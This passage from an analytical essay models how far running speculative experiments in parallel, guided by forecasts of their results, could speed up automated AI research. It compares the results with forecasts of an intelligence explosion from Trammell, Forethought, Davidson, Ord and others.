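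The table covers forecast accuracies of 50 percent (a coin flip), 82 percent and 95 percent. It assumes that every step has two branches, all forecasts are equally reliable, and all machines work on the same chain. The last column is more optimistic because it counts all time except the agents' reasoning as waiting.

| Next-step accuracy | Experiments at once | Steps per round | Speed-up, 87% waiting | Speed-up, 96.4% waiting |
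|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.82 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.82 | 100 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.82 | 1,000 | 14.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 15 |

Because the project spends 87 percent of its time waiting, running ahead can make it at most 7.7 times faster (1 / 0.13). Ten machines and 82 percent accuracy give a speed-up of 3.2, and 1,000 machines raise it only to 5.2.

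The extra machines also increase the total machine time a project takes up. A laboratory that reserves 10 machines and finishes a project 3.2 times faster uses about 3 times as much machine time as it would with one machine. With 1,000 machines, it uses about 190 times as much. A laboratory with other good uses for its GPUs would rarely choose that.

The figures for 95 percent accuracy are probably out of reach for now, even with a very good forecaster. In the *Athanor* campaign, 26 of 500 jobs failed, mostly because of bugs in the agents' own code. If one job in 19 fails in a way nobody has prepared for, a chain of results lasts about 19 steps on average before it breaks, however many machines the laboratory has.

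### Runs that take most of the machines

The number of experiments a laboratory can run at once depends on how large they are. If one training run takes 60 percent of the machines, a second run of the same size won't fit, so the laboratory completes one step per round and gets no speed-up, however accurate its forecasts are. If each run takes a quarter of the machines, four fit, and a laboratory with 82 percent forecast accuracy completes 3.0 steps per round. At the same accuracy, it completes 4.8 steps per round if each run takes a tenth of the machines, and 9.5 if each takes a hundredth.

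In all these cases, the laboratory has to stop all its other work. If it sets aside only a tenth of its machines for running ahead, it completes 4.8 steps per round instead of 9.5 when each run takes a hundredth of the total, and one step per round when each run takes a tenth.

This may get worse for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of new chips is growing now. Part of that growth comes from longer runs, which make each round longer.

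A laboratory can still run ahead on the small experiments that come before a large run. But it can't study the finished model until training ends, so the cycle can't be shorter than the large run. Suppose each new model takes six months of research and three months of training. If running ahead makes the research 4.5 times faster, the cycle shrinks from nine months to 4.3, which makes it only 2.1 times faster overall.

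### What a year of compute growth buys

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a laboratory's spare compute grows at the same rate, it doubles log₂ 2.5 = 1.3 times a year. By the entropy law, that adds about 1.3 steps per round each year at coin-flip accuracy and 1.9 at 82 percent accuracy. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, which would have added 2.6 and 3.8 steps per round, respectively.

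For a laboratory that runs 100 experiments at once with 82 percent prediction accuracy, a year's growth in compute raises the overall speed-up from 4.5 to 4.8. Raising accuracy to 95 percent without adding machines would add as many steps per round as nearly six years of compute growth.

A laboratory's compute may grow faster or slower than the world's. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a leading laboratory's compute could grow faster for a while if it took a larger share. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a year of growth would add 2.5 steps at 82 percent accuracy, which is still a small gain for more than three times the compute.

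### Trammell: making research divisible

Trammell argues that standard models of automated research leave out a limit on how fast technology can advance. In these models, technology can advance at any speed if there are enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team today, they won't double productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

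Trammell writes that it would help to have "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is a simulator of the production line accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once.

A forecaster of experimental results is a partial version of such a simulator. With 100 machines, a laboratory would complete 6.6 steps per round with no forecasting skill, 9.5 at 82 percent accuracy and 20.7 at 95 percent. Better forecasts make far more of those machines useful, which supports Trammell's main point.

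Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, automated research accelerates as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole, research still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

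If the forecaster never improves, running ahead does worse than even the last case. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year adds the same 1.9 steps per round every year. For a laboratory that starts at 9.5 steps, that is a 20 percent gain in the first year and about 10 percent by the sixth.

For steps per round to keep pace with compute, forecasts would have to improve very quickly. If the laboratory started with 1,000 machines and an 18 percent error rate, it would have to cut that rate to about 7 percent by the time it had 2,000 machines and to about 3 percent by the time it had 4,000. The error rate seems unlikely to keep falling this fast for long, because randomness in training limits how accurate forecasts can be.

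Trammell claims only that hardly anyone has measured the limit, not that it will prevent or even delay an acceleration. Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

Trammell also suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when adding more agents stops helping. Existing comparisons of parallel agents are a start, but they have mostly used tasks with few dependent steps.

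### Yudkowsky and Soares: thinking instead of testing

*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that even extremely intelligent minds must sometimes wait for experiments, but argues that they would wait much less than people expect because thinking can partly replace testing.

General relativity is the main example. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data during a solar eclipse in 1919. The wait held up little progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could see it was probably right. A civilisation that thought faster could also have found a quicker test.

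The speedups from thinking and from running ahead overlap, though. If a good reasoner can work out an experiment's result from old data, a laboratory can also safely start the next experiment before that result arrives. Skipping the first experiment therefore saves compute but adds little speed for a laboratory that already runs ahead.

The argument is stronger where thinking makes the experiments themselves faster. If faster tests give a laboratory the same information in half the time per round, its progress through the chain doubles however accurate its predictions are, whereas doubling its machines adds only a step or two.

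Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a civilisation can sometimes take both branches. The engineers who built the GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is full-tree speculation with one step and two branches, and the second clock was cheap compared with a satellite. The number of experiments grows quickly when each choice leads to another. Ten choices in a row, with ten possible answers each, would take more than a billion experiments.

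A better idea on the same page is to build one device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right. The branching factor is then 1, and the builder doesn't have to wait. In AI research, the equivalent might be a training recipe that works acceptably with either optimizer. The laboratory would accept a slightly worse recipe to avoid waiting, and could tune it later. This works only where such a compromise exists, and it's hard to see how one recipe could allow for ten different answers at each of 12 steps.

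The page's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and finished two years early after its methods and equipment improved. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, so the work became much faster, but the whole project took only 13 percent less time than planned.

### Forethought: how far compute holds research back

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate how fast research would go if AI did all of it. Its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

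Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. One expected a single project to go 50 percent faster, and another expected it to go ten times faster. They disagreed most about the effect of setting better priorities for staff and machines. One expected this to speed up a whole project by 5 percent, and another by 10 to 100 times. Estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at smaller scale ranged from 5 percent to tenfold.

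These estimates compare AI with human researchers, whose thinking and coding took up a much larger share of a project's time. An already automated campaign like *Athanor* has less to gain from faster thinking. If it spends 87 percent of its time waiting, removing everything else makes it only 1.15 times faster. Any further speedup has to come from fewer, shorter or better experiments, or from running ahead.

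In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used the same scenario in a simple economic model. With compute fixed, progress rises with the square root of the thinking that goes into research, so thinking 30 times faster speeds up progress √30 ≈ 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies that by only 2.8, for a total speed-up of 15, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. After comparing this result with surveys and other methods, they settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

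The model includes a penalty for parallel thinking but leaves out the length of an experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares a normal AI company with one that has the same compute but only a week to use it, 800 researchers instead of 4,000, and no researchers of above-median quality. The argument is that if the hurried company would get much less done, then a company with 50 times as much thinking time should get much more done. Their best guess is a 20-fold speed-up. They also set experiment length aside, explicitly asking readers to ignore any difference in how many experiments fit one after another, which is the difference that running ahead tries to overcome.

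The next table shows how many experiments a laboratory would have to run at once to reach these speeds through running ahead alone, assuming that progress is proportional to the number of serial steps and that thinking takes no time.

| Speed-up | Coin-flip results | 82% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Davidson and Houlden's median) | 255 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 (Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess) | 1 million | about 15,000 | about 80 |
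| 32 (Davidson and Houlden's upper end) | 4 billion | about 4 million | about 900 |

Running ahead could plausibly speed up small experiments by a factor of 8. At 82 percent accuracy, it could not reach a factor of 20 or 32 with any realistic number of machines, so most of a speed-up that large would have to come from other sources. None of these forecasts relies on running ahead, and in all of them much of the speed-up comes from better experiments.

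Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines the objection that limited compute would prevent such an explosion. Economists use a parameter, *ρ*, to describe how well one input can replace another. If thinking and compute matter equally at the start and *ρ* is negative, unlimited thinking with fixed compute can make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times faster. This limit is about 6 for a *ρ* of −0.4, a value from a study of American manufacturing, and 32 for a *ρ* of −0.2.

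Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and expects *ρ* to lie between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment uses. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability.

An efficiency gain speeds up a chain of dependent experiments most if the laboratory uses it to shorten runs. With 100 machines and 82 percent accuracy, running twice as many experiments at once raises steps per round by about 15 percent, while running the same number in half the time doubles the pace. Davidson's point therefore holds, provided the efficiency gain does shorten the runs and short runs still answer the question.

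Davidson argues that the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress. This is good evidence against the objection that this number strictly limits progress, although the total compute available for research grew enormously over the same period. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

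Waiting for results becomes a bigger problem as research speeds up. In the model from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, the growth rate is ten times higher and a doubling takes two weeks. That is enough time for only seven rounds of two-day experiments, compared with 68 during the first doubling. To fit in as many dependent steps as before, the laboratory would need either to shorten each round to about five hours or to complete ten steps per round, which takes about 130 experiments at once if it predicts results with 82 percent accuracy.

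Ord (2026) proves a related limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps build the generation time. In some models, capability goes to infinity by a particular date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a minimum training time rules out only the most extreme forecasts.

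### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how predictable frontier results are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable mind to learn a great deal from existing data. In Forethought's interviews, one researcher thought that past experiments give limited guidance and that noise limits how well anyone can choose the next one. Another noted that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 although it works on GPT-3. A forecaster that has seen only small experiments would probably fail to predict such a result, and large experiments are the ones a laboratory is least likely to have enough compute to run ahead.

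They also differ on whether forecasts will improve faster than research results become harder to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly models get better at choosing experiments and put their measurements into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The share of simulations in which better choices alone make research keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. But while better choices reduce the number of steps a project needs, they don't necessarily make the remaining results easier to predict.

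The *Athanor* campaign shows how results can become harder to predict. The agents' best score rose from 16 to 60 within the first day, then by only about seven points over the next three days. By then, the agents were often choosing between models whose scores differed by a point or two. When they retested 23 leading models, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases.

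If accuracy fell from 82 to 70 percent as a project matured, a laboratory with 100 machines would complete 7.4 steps per round instead of 9.5. If 87 percent of its time originally went to waiting, its overall speed-up would fall only from 4.5 to about 4.1. Accuracy therefore matters less for a single project of this kind than for the larger forecasts, which depend on completing 20 or more steps per round.

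The views also depend on whether compute or waiting for results limits research more, and people who say that "compute" holds research back may mean either. Comparing what a laboratory would gain from twice as many chips with what it would gain from chips twice as fast can distinguish the two. Either would double the progress of a laboratory with a long list of useful, independent experiments, but faster chips would help much more if each experiment depended on the result of the one before.

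For now, compute seems to limit research more than ideas do in many places. One interviewee said that laboratories already have a backlog of experiments to run, and the *Athanor* agents had hardly any GPU time to spare. But all four of those agents chose the same main source of training data within an hour, and they soon dropped the few alternatives they tried. Agents that think so alike may run out of independent ideas well before they run out of compute, and they could then use the spare compute to run ahead.
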